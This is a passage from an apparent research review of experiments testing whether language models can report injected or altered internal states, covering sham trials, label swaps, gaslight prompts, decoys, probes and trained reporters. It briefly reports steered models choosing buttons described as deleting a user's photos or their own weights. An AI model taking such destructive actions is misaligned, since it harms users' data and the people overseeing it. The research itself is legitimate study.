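With concept injection, the experimenter can rule out inference from the text by pairing every injected trial with a sham trial that has exactly the same text. A reader who sees only the text must respond in the same way to both. Its margin can depend on the mapping but not on the state:

L = b0 + bm·m

Both br and bw are therefore zero, however good the reader is. If the model has a positive br on these trials, the altered activations must have caused it.

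The text before the answer has to stay the same, so the model can't write anything before it answers or see its answers from earlier trials. Zou and colleagues ruled out writing before the answer by scoring only the first token of the response.

Even when the text is fixed, a model can apply its usual rule for interpreting text to the altered activations. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues kept the question the same and injected activations that represented the suggested answer. The share of trials on which Gemma labelled that answer's dominance "high" rose from 17% to 47%. Injecting an unrelated name had much less effect, so the increase wasn't a general effect of disturbing the activations.

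But if Gemma normally estimates dominance from the names in the question, strengthening its representation of one name could change the estimate in the same way. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary processing of the injected content could explain the result. Singh and colleagues address a related problem by comparing injections with prompts that push the same concept.

When a state arises from the text, the experimenter can't hold the text fixed while studying it. They can instead give the same task to a text-only reader, which sees everything the model saw and wrote but has no access to the model's activations. The reader should get the same examples, labels and mappings as the model.

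*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a simple version in which a model writes a sentence and then judges whether its sampling temperature was high or low. The researchers compare its accuracy with that of a different model and that of the same model in a new conversation, each given only the original prompt and the sentence. Including the same model is helpful because it is equally skilled at judging text. We expect both to do about as well as the model that wrote the sentence, because that model, like Gemini in Comșa and Shanahan's example, can infer its temperature only from the text.

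Researchers can also train a different model to predict the first model's responses. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) suggests this as a test for privileged access.

If a text-only reader does as well as the model, the model's success is no evidence of privileged access. A reader that does worse may have missed something in the text, so the experimenter should try several capable readers before concluding that the model used its internal state.

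## What can still explain answers that follow the swap?

Suppose the text is identical on injected and sham trials, and the model's answers still reverse when the labels do. The altered activations must have caused those answers, and a direct push toward one label can't explain them. But the answers may not be self-reports. The model may have matched the injected concept to a word in the instructions, detected an anomaly without identifying its source, or treated the injected state as a property of the text.

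### Looking up the injected concept

Suppose the instructions say that X means "pain" and Y means "calm", and the experimenter injects a pain vector. The vector activates the concept of pain. The word "pain" in the instructions matches that concept and "calm" doesn't, so the model answers X. If the experimenter swaps the meanings, the same matching leads it to answer Y. The model can therefore follow the swap by translating the injected concept into its current label, without registering that it is in pain or that anything has happened to it.

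The label margin can't reveal this. Let s be +1 when the experimenter injects pain and −1 when the experimenter injects calm, and suppose each injection adds an amount a to the margin of the label whose meaning it matches. The margin for X is then

L = a·s·m

so br = a and bw = 0, exactly as for a correct report. Revealing the mapping after the injection doesn't help, because the lookup happens when the model reads the mapping. More neutral letters don't help either, because the match is with the words that define them.

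This is less of a problem when the labels stand for "altered" and "unaltered", because a vector for "ocean" has no obvious connection with either word. When the labels stand for the injected concepts themselves, the experimenter needs a control in which the steered model uses the same labels to judge something other than its own state.

### Ferrara's study of injected pain

Ferrara used this control to test whether models report an injected state of pain. Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg had earlier found a direction in open models' activations that separates descriptions of pain from similar descriptions of fear, sadness and harmless bodily sensations. Injecting this direction made fine-tuned models much more likely to press buttons described as deleting a user's photographs or the model's own weights. Because it changed what the models did, Ferrara asked whether they would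 also say that anything had changed.

Ferrara tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 32B. He also tested both Qwen models with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that Tagliabue and colleagues had trained to stop the model denying that it has feelings. Each model worked through 120 neutral tasks. Ferrara added the vector while the model read the task and wrote its answer, then removed it and asked in a new message what had changed. The options were pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, and nothing. Ferrara used three wordings of the question and four injection strengths, from half to two and a half times the strength in the earlier work.

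Besides sham trials, Ferrara used two controls:

- On some trials, the vector pointed in a random direction, and Ferrara scaled it to disturb the model's predictions as much as the pain vector did.
- In a text-only condition, the model read the same conversation, including the answer it had written under the injection, with no vector anywhere.

The five model versions named pain on a total of 4 of 7,200 trials with the pain vector. All four came from Llama with one wording at the highest strength. Given the text alone, Llama named pain on 3 of the same 120 tasks.

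"Pain" may not be the best word for the state this vector creates. When Ferrara had Llama continue prompts ending in "I feel:", 9 of 10 continuations at the original strength contained words such as "guilty" or "worthless", and none contained a word for physical pain. An accurate report of this state might therefore be "sadness", or an option that wasn't on the list. But this can't explain most of the results, because the models without adapters nearly always answered that nothing had changed.

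The visible text can produce more reports of pain than the injection does. Ferrara also had Qwen2.5 7B choose between a button connected to nothing and one that would relieve its pain but delete the user's files or family photographs. After the model chose a harmful button, it named pain in 5.8% of reports with the vector active over the conversation, and in 15.2% with the vector removed and the same conversation left in place. The button descriptions mention pain, so the model could have taken the word from them.

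### The same injection and someone else's passage

One objection to these results is that the vector was no longer active when the model answered. Ferrara therefore repeated the test with the vector active throughout the question and the report. At about the original strength, the 7B Qwen model with the adapter named pain in 1.9% of reports, and the other four versions never did.

At two and a half times that strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of its reports about itself. Under the same injection, it judged someone else's neutral passage to be painful on 38.3% of trials. The injection therefore affected Llama's judgement of the passage about as much as its description of itself. Without this second measurement, the self-reports could be read as a sign that Llama was in pain.

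The high-strength results can't rule out a small difference between self-reports and passage judgments, because the models had largely stopped answering the question. Qwen2.5 7B responded to a question about its feelings with "I am so damned worthless", and wrote about its own worthlessness again when judging a passage about a kitchen table. Between 65% and 100% of the reports contained no usable answer, so Ferrara had another model classify them. For Llama, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −11 to +10 percentage points. The lower-strength results are more informative because the models could still answer normally.

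Sadness and fear gave more mixed results. Ferrara tested both emotions in five versions of the models at two injection strengths, for a total of 20 comparisons. The table shows the six in which the model named the injected emotion more often in answers about itself than in answers about the passage.

| Emotion and model | Strength | About itself | About the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear, Qwen2.5 7B | High | 37.2% | 7.5% |
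| Fear, Qwen2.5 7B with adapter | Original | 11.9% | 1.7% |
| Fear, Qwen2.5 32B | High | 15.8% | 0% |
| Fear, Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 1.7% | 0% |
| Sadness, Qwen2.5 32B | High | 43.9% | 28.3% |
| Sadness, Llama 3.1 8B | High | 5.3% | 0.8% |

Translation through meaning predicts similar rates in both columns, so these cases deserve attention. But no model version showed the excess for the same emotion at both strengths, and in two other comparisons the model named sadness less often about itself.

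The self-reports may also have relied partly on clues in the text. They followed an answer that the model had written under the injection, while the passage was a neutral answer written without one. A model with no injection recognised fear in 62% to 78% of the answers written under the high-strength fear vector, so a steered model could have picked up the same clues from its own answer. The same injection might also affect self-reports more than judgments about the passage, because the passage is visibly neutral and the model has less evidence against a mistaken answer about its own state.

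### Two letters in both orders

Ferrara also asked models whether the injected pattern was closer to one state or another, for example "(A) pain or (B) sadness", and used both orders. This test has most of what the missing experiment requires, including injected and sham trials, two letters that swap meanings, and a question that appears only after the injection. However, Ferrara asked which state was present, not whether anything had changed, and combined the results for the two orders, so we can't calculate br and bw.

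The models chose the injected state more often than they did from the text alone in 6 of 162 comparisons, and less often in 20. The largest increase was in Llama, which chose joy over sadness on 86% of trials with the high-strength joy vector, compared with 60% from the text alone.

Llama's result for joy is weaker than it looks, because the sadness vector also moved Llama toward joy, from 53% to 63%. The joy vector produced an increase of 26 points and the sadness vector 11, and we can split these increases in the same way as margins under two mappings. Half their sum, about 18 points, is a general shift toward "joy" whichever vector Ferrara injected. Half their difference, about 7 points, is the only part that depends on the injected emotion.

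The injected concept had a more specific effect on the probabilities when Ferrara gave the models eleven lettered options in shuffled order. In Qwen2.5 7B, with and without the adapter, high-strength vectors for joy, calm, the ocean and music raised the probability of the matching option more than that of any other option on 15% to 55% of tasks, compared with 9% expected from random ranking. The vectors for pain and sadness never had a clear effect like this.

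Translation through meaning could produce answers that follow the swap. An ocean vector matches the phrase "a pattern about the ocean" whichever letter is beside it, so shuffling the letters leaves the effect in place. A weak but real self-report would produce the same result. Results from injections at an early layer fit translation through meaning somewhat better, because the vectors for sadness, joy and the ocean changed the models' actual choices between two letters at that layer. Ferrara suggests that an early-layer vector still carries the word it was made from.

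### A prompt that looks like an injection

Even if a model can't be looking up the injected concept, it may be responding to anything unusual in its state rather than to the injection itself. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh and colleagues point out that on Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are always true or false together. Correct answers therefore can't show which of the two the model detects.

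Singh and colleagues separated them with a "gaslight" condition. They did not change the activations, but added about 20 sentences before the usual instructions. These told the model, for example, that it was obsessed with sushi and that everything it wanted to say related to sushi. This may put the model in an unusual state, but any oddness comes from the text. The model answered with a digit, which stood for either "injected" or "not injected". The table shows how often three of the models answered "injected".

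| Model | Nothing done | Injection | Gaslight prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma would pass an ordinary test with sham trials, since it never reported an injection on those trials. But it reported injections more than four times as often after the gaslight prompt as after a real injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which detected injections best, also labelled gaslight trials as injections.

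With only two options, "injected" is an understandable answer to a prompt that pushes the model strongly toward a particular thought. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option for a manipulated prompt. They tried two wordings, one of them laid out as a conversation. With that wording, Llama 3.1 70B gave the following answers.

| What the experimenter did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Manipulated prompt" |
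|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injection | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Gaslight prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the model can't reliably tell the two interventions apart, though it shows some sensitivity to the difference. When it said something had been done, it chose "injection" 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% of the time after a gaslight prompt. These figures come from the layer and strength at which each model did best, so they probably overstate how well the models usually do.

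In the bottom row, the model chose "manipulated prompt" only 28% of the time, even though the 20 sentences about one subject were easy to see in the prompt. It could have answered correctly without access to its activations, so its failure may come partly from difficulty with the question or the answer options. A control task about a visible fact can detect this kind of failure.

Singh and colleagues caution that a system could monitor its own states without knowing what had caused them, so confusing a prompt with an injection doesn't prove that it lacks introspection. The gaslight results do show that an answer of "injected" may mean only that something seemed unusual. Swapping the labels wouldn't reveal this, just as it wouldn't reveal a rule that responds to the norm of the activations.

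### Typos, capitals and French

Visible oddities can have the same effect when the model has to say where an injection happened. In the location test with five sentences, a commenter on an online forum changed the text of one sentence instead of its activations. The prompt still stated that one sentence contained an injected thought. The table shows how often the models chose the changed sentence.

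| Change to one sentence | Qwen2.5 14B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Injection, with normal text | 90% | 90% |
| Typos | 100% | 100% |
| All capitals | 92% | 85% |
| Translation into French | 87% | 87% |
| No change | 20% | 20% |

When there is no injection but the prompt states that there is one, the unusual sentence is a sensible guess. The commenter therefore ran a second test with an injection in one sentence and a decoy in another. When the decoy contained typos, the model chose it on 94% of trials and the injected sentence on 6%. When the decoy was in capitals, the model chose it on 71% of trials and the injected sentence on 28%. A French decoy was less distracting, and the model chose it on 37% of trials and the injected sentence on 60%.

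Warning the model that one sentence might be an unusual-looking decoy hardly changed its choices when the decoy had typos, was in capitals or was in French. When the decoy was gibberish, the warning raised the share of correct choices from 7% to 21%, but the model still chose the gibberish 64% of the time. These figures come from a forum comment, but they are a good reason to include visible decoys in any test that asks a model to locate an injection.

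The results from Zou and colleagues suggest that not every oddity has this effect. In their test with ten positions, the models rarely chose an out-of-place word, and they located random vectors as large as the concept vectors less often than chance. A detector that could locate any disturbance should have located those vectors too. The models could also answer "none", which may partly explain why they chose visible oddities so rarely.

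### Detecting an injection without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect that something has been injected but not what it is, which they call content-agnostic detection. In Qwen3-235B, the detection rate reached 54% of coherent answers at the best layer, but the rate of correctly naming the concept did not exceed 14% at any layer. For Llama 3.1 405B, the two rates reached 32% and 13%.

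Lederman and Mahowald then tried to change one ability without changing the other. They replaced the model's "Ok." after the instructions in Lindsey's prompt with the concept they were about to inject, such as "Bread." With this hint, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose by up to 18 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11. The hint never led either model to claim an injection on sham trials, which counts against the models simply reacting to a strange word in the conversation.

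They also stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before Qwen began to answer. Detection barely changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was at later layers. This fits the timing of the guesses, since wrong ones appeared after about 12 words on average, and correct ones after about 15 words with injection at layer 20 and 43 with injection at layer 35. Qwen seems to start with a default guess such as "apple", which the injected concept replaces only if the continuing injection is strong enough.

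Lederman and Mahowald also note that the wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. These guesses tended to be more concrete, positive and common words, even with "apple" left out. But their grading instructions counted any guess in the same semantic neighbourhood as correct, such as "hamburger" for "food", so wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concept almost by definition. The low rate of correct guesses is better evidence, because most detections came without the right concept even under such generous grading.

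If this account is right, translation through meaning probably doesn't explain the detection answers, because a model that detects only that something is unusual has no concept to look up.

### Asking about another model

A model may detect an effect of the injection and attribute it to whoever the question is about. Lederman and Mahowald showed Qwen a transcript in which a researcher asks another model about injected thoughts, then asked Qwen whether that model had received one. Qwen had no evidence about the other model, but at many layers an injection in its own activations made it answer "yes" about the other model as often as about itself.

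At some early layers, Qwen claimed injections in itself much more often than in the other model. Lederman and Mahowald first took this as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. They later noticed that the question about the other model was much longer, and rewrote the question about Qwen in the same long format. Qwen then claimed injections in itself at those layers about as often as in the other model, so the format of the question had produced most of the difference.

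Lederman and Mahowald also tried a short question about a second participant called "Chat". Qwen then claimed injections in Chat far more often than it had with the long transcript, though in many cases still less often than in itself. The remaining gap gives some support to direct access, but they say they are less confident in it than before.

Other false claims also became more common under injection. After the experimenter told Qwen that it would be able to feel its hands half the time, it said it could feel them on 29% of trials at layer 30 and the highest strength. Asked in a similar format whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, it said yes on 16% of coherent trials. Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims at the same setting, so a general willingness to accept strange claims explains only part of the effect.

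The same comparison would work with arbitrary labels. An experimenter could ask the model about itself and about another model, using the same injection and both mappings, and compare br for the two questions. The questions should have the same length and format, or the experimenter could repeat the mistake that Lederman and Mahowald corrected.

### Choosing between Zone K7 and Zone M2

An injected state can also become attached to something in the conversation. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, studied this with choices between two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They made a vector from the difference between passages about pleasant states, such as contentment and relief, and passages about unpleasant ones, such as dread and frustration. The stronger version of their experiment has four steps:

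1. With no injection, the model "visits" each zone six times and writes a few sentences about each visit.
2. The experimenter runs the finished conversation through the model again, adding the pleasant or unpleasant vector only during the visits to one randomly chosen zone.
3. The experimenter removes the vector and asks which zone the model wants to continue in.
4. The experimenter compares the answer with the one the model gives after reading the same conversation without any injection.

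If S is the zone with the injection and U is the other zone, the margin is m = log p(S) − log p(U). The effect of the injection is the margin with it minus the margin without it. Since both runs contain the same words, any difference must come from the stored activations.

In five of seven models, a pleasant vector made the model more likely to choose the zone and an unpleasant one made it less likely, and these effects were larger at higher strengths. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B showed no reliable effect. Random vectors of the same size had much smaller effects. In an earlier version of the experiment, the models wrote the descriptions while the vectors were injected, and the descriptions alone also affected the choice. Berg and Kaiser call the effect of the descriptions the text channel and the additional effect of the stored activations the hidden-state channel.

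They then asked which zone the model would rather avoid. If the vector had merely made the name "Zone K7" more likely, it would have done so for both questions. Instead, the effect changed direction in every model that had shown one. Averaging the effect on "continue" with the reversed effect on "avoid" is the same calculation that isolates br. By this measure, the pleasant–unpleasant direction had a larger effect than any of 24 random directions in all seven models.

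The zone experiment uses fixed text and arbitrary names, and the model's answers follow the reversal. This could be because the model remembers feeling good in one zone and bad in the other. To test this, Berg and Kaiser rewrote the visits so that someone called Maya made them, injected the vector during the descriptions of her visits, and asked the model which zone it would choose for itself. The table shows the effect of Maya's visits divided by the effect of the model's own, so a ratio of 1 means that the two effects were equal.

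| Conversation and question | OLMo 2 32B | Qwen2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate conversations, "continue" and "leave" combined | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Separate conversations, "continue" only | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Separate conversations, the model will be sent to a zone | 1.11 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| Both visitors in one conversation | 0.88 | 0.80 | Not tested |

The ratio varies with the wording, but no model consistently gave more weight to its own visits. When the model and Maya visited the zones in the same conversation, the model's visits counted somewhat more in its own choice, and Maya's counted more in its prediction of her choice, so the models partly tracked who had visited which zone. But when they predicted the choice of Sam, a third person who had visited neither zone, the injections affected that prediction at least as much as the model's own choice.

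Berg and Kaiser conclude that the injected state mostly becomes a value attached to the zone, which anyone choosing between the zones can use. This is a serious problem for using such choices as self-reports. The answer depends on a state that the text doesn't reveal, and it reverses when it should, but it is closer to "Zone K7 is a good place" than to "I felt good there". Berg and Kaiser don't present the choices as introspection, and they leave open whether the state involves any experience. Their comparison with Maya would be just as useful in a study that does claim to measure introspection.

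### Does noticing an anomaly count as introspection?

Zou and colleagues reply to the argument that models merely detect anomalies by saying that anomaly detection can itself be introspective. Following Lindsey's criteria, they count detecting a change inside the model as introspection if the report depends on the change, the influence stays inside the model, and the change isn't translated directly into an answer. Lindsey guessed that the simplest introspective mechanism would be an anomaly detector, so it would be odd to disqualify a model for having one.

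Zou and colleagues are right that the gaslight results don't explain away the answers in their task. Their prompt is the same with and without an injection, so an odd prompt can't produce the difference between the answers. For the condition about direct translation, they rely on experiments in which information about the injected position wasn't enough to make the model report it. This is good evidence about the position labels but weaker evidence about detection, because "none" always meant the same thing.

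Singh and colleagues could accept all of this and still object that the signal may not be a second-order representation, because an ordinary feature detector connected to an answer could produce the same reports.

Lederman and Mahowald take a position between these two. They think models can introspect, but compare the ability to Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's influential 1977 account of people, in which much of what people say about their own mental processes is a plausible guess. On this view, when a model correctly detects a disturbance and then outputs "apple", the detection is introspective but the description is largely made up.

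The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "introspection", which no experiment will settle, but experiments can test whether the same signal also responds to odd text. An experimenter could use the same two arbitrary labels on trials with an injection, trials with typos or an obsessive prompt, and ordinary trials, and measure how much each shifts the answer toward "altered". If odd text has as much effect as an injection, then the model is using the label to mean "something is unusual", whatever the instructions say. Zou and colleagues could still call that introspection when the text is fixed, but anyone using the answers to detect tampering would get false alarms from typos.

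## If a model reports nothing, is the state out of its reach?

When a model answers "unaltered" on every trial, we can't tell from the transcript alone whether it has no information about the injection, has information that never changes its answer, or has lost track of what the labels mean.

### Eight models at chance

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, which Ferrara released in August 2026, reports a large null result from over 78,000 measurements. He gave eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters questions from standard benchmarks, altered part of their computation, and asked them whether anything had changed. The alterations silenced, rescaled or replaced activations, so there was no concept for the models to name.

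He scored the answers by AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the probability that a randomly chosen altered trial gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sham trial, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(altered > sham) + ½·P(altered = sham)

Chance is 0.5 and perfect discrimination is 1. Suppose the score is just "yes" or "no", and the model says "yes" on a share H of altered trials and a share F of sham trials. The formula then becomes

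AUROC = ½ + (H − F)/2

A model that always gives the same answer, whether "yes" or "no", has an AUROC of 0.5. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and sham trials, H was 0.14 percentage points higher than F, which gives an AUROC of 0.5007. Ferrara also calculated how large an advantage could have gone undetected, and concluded that the true AUROC is below 0.5015.

This bound is less general than it sounds because all 11,216 pairs come from two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, which rarely varied their answers. Qwen almost always answered that nothing had changed, and Mistral usually answered that something had. A large sample of nearly constant answers gives a very precise estimate of 0.5, but that estimate mostly reflects each model's tendency to repeat the same answer. The comparison of all eight models has only 508 pairs, and two models contributed just 10 and 12 because most of their replies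 contained no usable answer.

Ferrara also included trials with a random direction, which he meant to disrupt the model's output as much as the main intervention did, but the match was close only for Qwen2.5 7B. These trials complicate the null result because GLM-4 9B reported a change on 38% of them, compared with 7% of trials with the main intervention and 5% of sham trials. Ferrara takes this as a reaction to general disturbance rather than access to the particular thing he had altered. But a random direction also changes the activations, so "yes" was the correct answer. GLM may have detected some alterations and missed others, or the random direction may have pushed it toward "yes". An unrelated control question would help distinguish these explanations.

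The kind of intervention matters. Llama 3.1 8B performed at chance in Ferrara's test but well above chance in the location test by Zou and colleagues, who had chosen favourable concepts and settings.

### Was there anything to report?

A null result is informative only if the state was present and the test could have registered a report of it. Ferrara checked both.

For the first check, he trained linear probes on the activations of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B to distinguish altered from sham trials. At the altered layer, the probes were right on 95.8% and 75.0% of 48 new examples, where chance was 50%. At deeper layers they made no errors, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

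Ferrara concludes that the information was still available where the model would have to form its report, but the evidence doesn't quite show this. Each probe read an average over all the tokens in the prompt, whereas the model answers from the last one. The experimenter also changed the numbers the probes read, so it is unsurprising that a probe could find the change. The pain study gives better evidence for Ferrara's conclusion, because its probe read only the last token before the report and still separated pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy.

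For the second check, Ferrara trained a copy of Qwen2.5 7B to report alterations in 400 random directions, as a known positive. On 100 new directions, it was right on all 100 altered trials and all 100 sham trials, so the scoring can detect a report when a model makes one. Under Ferrara's rules, a null result that passes both checks applies only to the models, interventions and questions tested, and doesn't show that a model lacks all introspective access.

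An experiment with swapped labels would need a different known positive, because the current one always used the same answer for the same state. The experimenter would have to train a model under many mappings and test it with labels not used in training. Otherwise, a null result might only mean that models of this size can't combine a report with a changing mapping.

### The same answer with different confidence

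In the eight-model comparison, Qwen2.5 7B reported no change on all 94 altered and 96 sham trials with usable answers. But its stated confidence averaged 0.62 on altered trials and 0.86 on sham trials. The AUROC for confidence was 0.647, which means that a randomly chosen altered trial will have lower confidence than a randomly chosen sham trial about 65% of the time, counting ties as half.

This was the largest of eight such estimates, and Ferrara didn't correct for selecting it, but its 95% interval (0.572 to 0.723) is well above 0.5. An intervention that made Qwen less sure of everything would produce the same difference, so the obvious control is to measure Qwen's confidence on an unrelated question. Even so, anyone who recorded only the yes-or-no answers would have concluded that the intervention didn't affect Qwen's output.

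Label margins can reveal a hidden difference in the same way. Suppose the margin for "yes" averages −6 on sham trials and −5 on altered ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each condition. A program that always picks the likelier answer will almost never pick "yes", so the AUROC of its answers will be 0.5. The AUROC of the margins will be 0.76, because AUROC depends only on how the scores are ordered, and a constant tendency to say "no" lowers them all equally.

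With arbitrary labels, the experimenter can run each trial under both mappings and average the margins of the label that means "altered". In terms of the four influences on the margin, the average is

½·[(b0 + bw·s + bm + br·s) − (b0 + bw·s − bm − br·s)] = bm + br·s

The preference for one letter (b0) and the word association (bw) cancel out. A default denial stays in the average as a negative bm, but because it is the same on every trial, it can't change the AUROC. The score then depends only on br and noise, although br still includes any push toward affirming.

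### The same injection with a different prompt

If a model's default "no" masks a real signal, a better prompt might reveal it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a large effect of prompting in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, even though they stopped the injection before asking the question. With a plain prompt, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When they added the text explaining how a model might detect injections, the probability was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one, so false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

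In a post about this work, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues describe the model as a collection of circuits, some of which suppress claims of introspection while others promote them. They argue that even a tiny rise in "yes" is meaningful if it occurs only with an injection, because some part of the model must then be responding to the injection. But the same rise would occur if the injection made the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, so the argument still needs control questions.

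Removing a constant push toward "no" can't explain the whole effect of the added text. If we treat the averages as coming from a single question, injection raised the margin by about 0.4 with the plain prompt and by about 4.4 with the text. An increase of 0.4 would raise a probability of 0.8% to only 1.2%. Even allowing for rounding in the published figures, the text made the answer at least five times as sensitive to the injection.

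The researchers also converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities. The effect of injection on the probability of "yes" appeared around layer 48 of 64 and peaked near layer 60, where that probability approached 100%. The effect then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. This looks like suppression, but they didn't test the cause. The method decodes an unfinished computation as if it were the final output, so a high probability at layer 60 doesn't mean that the model was about to say "yes".

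A null result can depend heavily on the prompt. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues note that Singh and colleagues did not reproduce the effect in Qwen2.5 72B. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got 55% accuracy from this model with their own plain prompt, and 79% to 94% when they added any of five texts. One of the five was meaningless filler, so the model can't have needed an explanation of how introspection works. However, the best of 24 prompts will look good partly by luck, so an experimenter should choose the prompt with one set of concepts and measure accuracy with another.

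### Features that hold a default "no"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives a more detailed account of a default "no" in Gemma 3 27B. Macar and colleagues studied features, which are patterns in the model's computation that respond to particular kinds of content. Some features push the model towards answering "no" rather than "yes" to the detection question. Many of these are most active when there is no injection, and become less active as an injection gets stronger. A much larger number of features earlier in the model each respond to certain disturbances, and together they weaken the "no" features. When the default is weak enough, the model reports a thought.

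If this account is right, the default is part of the detector, not only an obstacle to a report the model would otherwise make. The base version of Gemma largely lacks this arrangement, which develops in later training, and can't tell injected trials from sham trials. In OLMo, the ability to tell them apart first appeared when the model learned from comparisons between better and worse responses.

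The features favouring "no" stay more active for concepts that Gemma seldom detects. Zou and colleagues found something similar in their three models, whose gate heads responded more strongly to concepts the models located well. When a model fails to report a concept, there may have been some evidence for it, but too little to overcome the default.

Macar and colleagues chose these features by how strongly they favour "no" over "yes". The same features might also favour Y when Y means "unaltered", so it is unclear whether arbitrary labels avoid this default.

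### Teaching a model to name its experts

Researchers can also train a model to report a state and see whether it learns to. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, did this with a state that occurs in normal use. Some language models have layers containing groups of modules called experts. In each of these layers, a router scores the experts for every token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Geiping's main model, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, has 22 such layers, each of which sends a token to four of its 32 experts. After an ordinary exchange, the user asks, for example, which expert in layer 17 scored highest for the word "cat", and the model has to give that expert's number.

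Expert numbers are about as arbitrary as labels can be. Renumbering the experts would leave the model's later computations unchanged, so a model can learn which number belongs to which expert only through training. Without that training, it would fail this test even if it had perfect access to its routing. The experimenter can check every answer against the router's actual choice.

Training changes a model's weights, and often its routing too, so Geiping recomputed the correct answers at every step. The table shows how often the trained models answered correctly in conversation. The lookup baseline gives the most common answer for the same token and layer, without using the rest of the text.

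| Question | Uniform guessing | Lookup | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked expert | 3.1% | 19.0% | 62.8% |
| Expert at a given lower rank | 3.1% | 8.6% | 26.5% |
| Leading expert's share of the routing weight | 1.0% | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| Likeliest next token, other than the one that followed | Under 0.01% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| Probability of the next token, as read at an earlier layer | 1.0% | 76.5% | 78.1% |

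The last row has the highest accuracy but shows almost no ability, because the lookup does nearly as well. The result for the highest-ranked expert shows much more. A model that Geiping trained on this question alone was right 70.5% of the time overall and 62.5% on the harder cases that the lookup got wrong.

But the lookup is a weak substitute for a predictor that sees only the text. Apart from tiny numerical differences, the text and the weights determine the routing, so the trained model may have learned to predict the router's choice from the context. Training a second model on the same questions and answers would show how much the text alone can explain.

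When the correct answer had changed during training, the trained models mostly gave the new one. This rules out a fixed memory of the original routing, but a rule based on the text could also have produced the new answers.

Two other tests come closer to keeping the text fixed while the state changes. In the first, two experts have nearly equal scores, so which one ranks first can depend on whether the conversation is processed alone or in a batch with others. The trained model usually named one of the two but did no better than chance at naming the one that ranked first. In the second, Geiping forced changes in the routing. The model's answers matched the new routing more often than chance in most versions, but not when a random expert replaced the highest-ranked one.

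That exception matters because the text contains no clue to which expert was randomly chosen. If a forced change promotes an expert that already ranked high, a model guessing from the text will sometimes name it by luck. Geiping points out that forced changes can also damage the computation that the report relies on, so the failure isn't conclusive. Still, the evidence that these models read their routing is weaker than 70% accuracy suggests.

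### Did training reveal the ability or create it?

A report that a model was trained to give is weak evidence about the untrained model if the training could have created a new path from the state to the answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues changed only the prompt, so whatever their added text elicited was possible with the model's existing weights.

Macar and colleagues came close to this by training a small addition to Gemma's activations that is the same on every trial. It raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no false positives. A constant addition can't indicate whether there was an injection, so Gemma's existing weights must have produced the difference between injected and sham trials. Macar and colleagues conclude that the addition mainly amplifies existing mechanisms. The case for this is good but incomplete, because Gemma wasn't simply doing the same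 thing more strongly. With the addition, the main feature behind the default "no" mattered less and other features mattered more.

Ferrara and Geiping trained weights that could create a new path, and abilities learned this way often transfer poorly. Geiping's routing model detected injected concepts on only 1.2% of trials. A model trained on questions about its next-token predictions reported 20.6% of injections, but also claimed an injection on 34.9% of trials without one.

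Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Demitri Africa had more success when they trained a Qwen2.5 32B model to detect concept vectors. According to Singh and colleagues, it detected 95.5% of injections with no false positives. But Ferrara notes that the skill carries over only to vectors close to those used in training. His own pain reporter was right on every new task, but it labeled many untrained states "nothing".

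Poor transfer doesn't prove that training created the ability, because a model might have broad access to its states and learn to use it for only one question. More specific transfer tests would help to show what the model has learned. Geiping's task could be adapted as follows:

- **New states.** The experimenter trains the model on some layers and tests it on others. The model can't know the expert numbers in a layer it hasn't learned about, so the test should ask whether two tokens had the same top expert.
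- **New labels.** The prompt gives two experts invented names, and the model has to use those names. A link that leads only to a spoken number would fail.
- **Reversed labels.** The prompt states that experts 5 and 9 have exchanged numbers for this conversation. A model with a fixed link would keep giving the old numbers and be wrong about both experts, much as a rat that has learned one lever for a drug would keep pressing it after the experimenter reassigned the levers.

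The experimenter can also test a different task. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* trains a model with about a billion parameters to say which of ten sentences received an injection, then tests whether the model can compare injection strengths without training on that task.

A model that passed the reversed-label test would have learned more than a fixed link between a state and a number. But training could still have produced the whole ability, including the ability to apply a new mapping. To find out whether the model had the ability before that training, the experimenter has to limit what training can add, as Macar and colleagues did, or leave the weights unchanged and change only the prompt.
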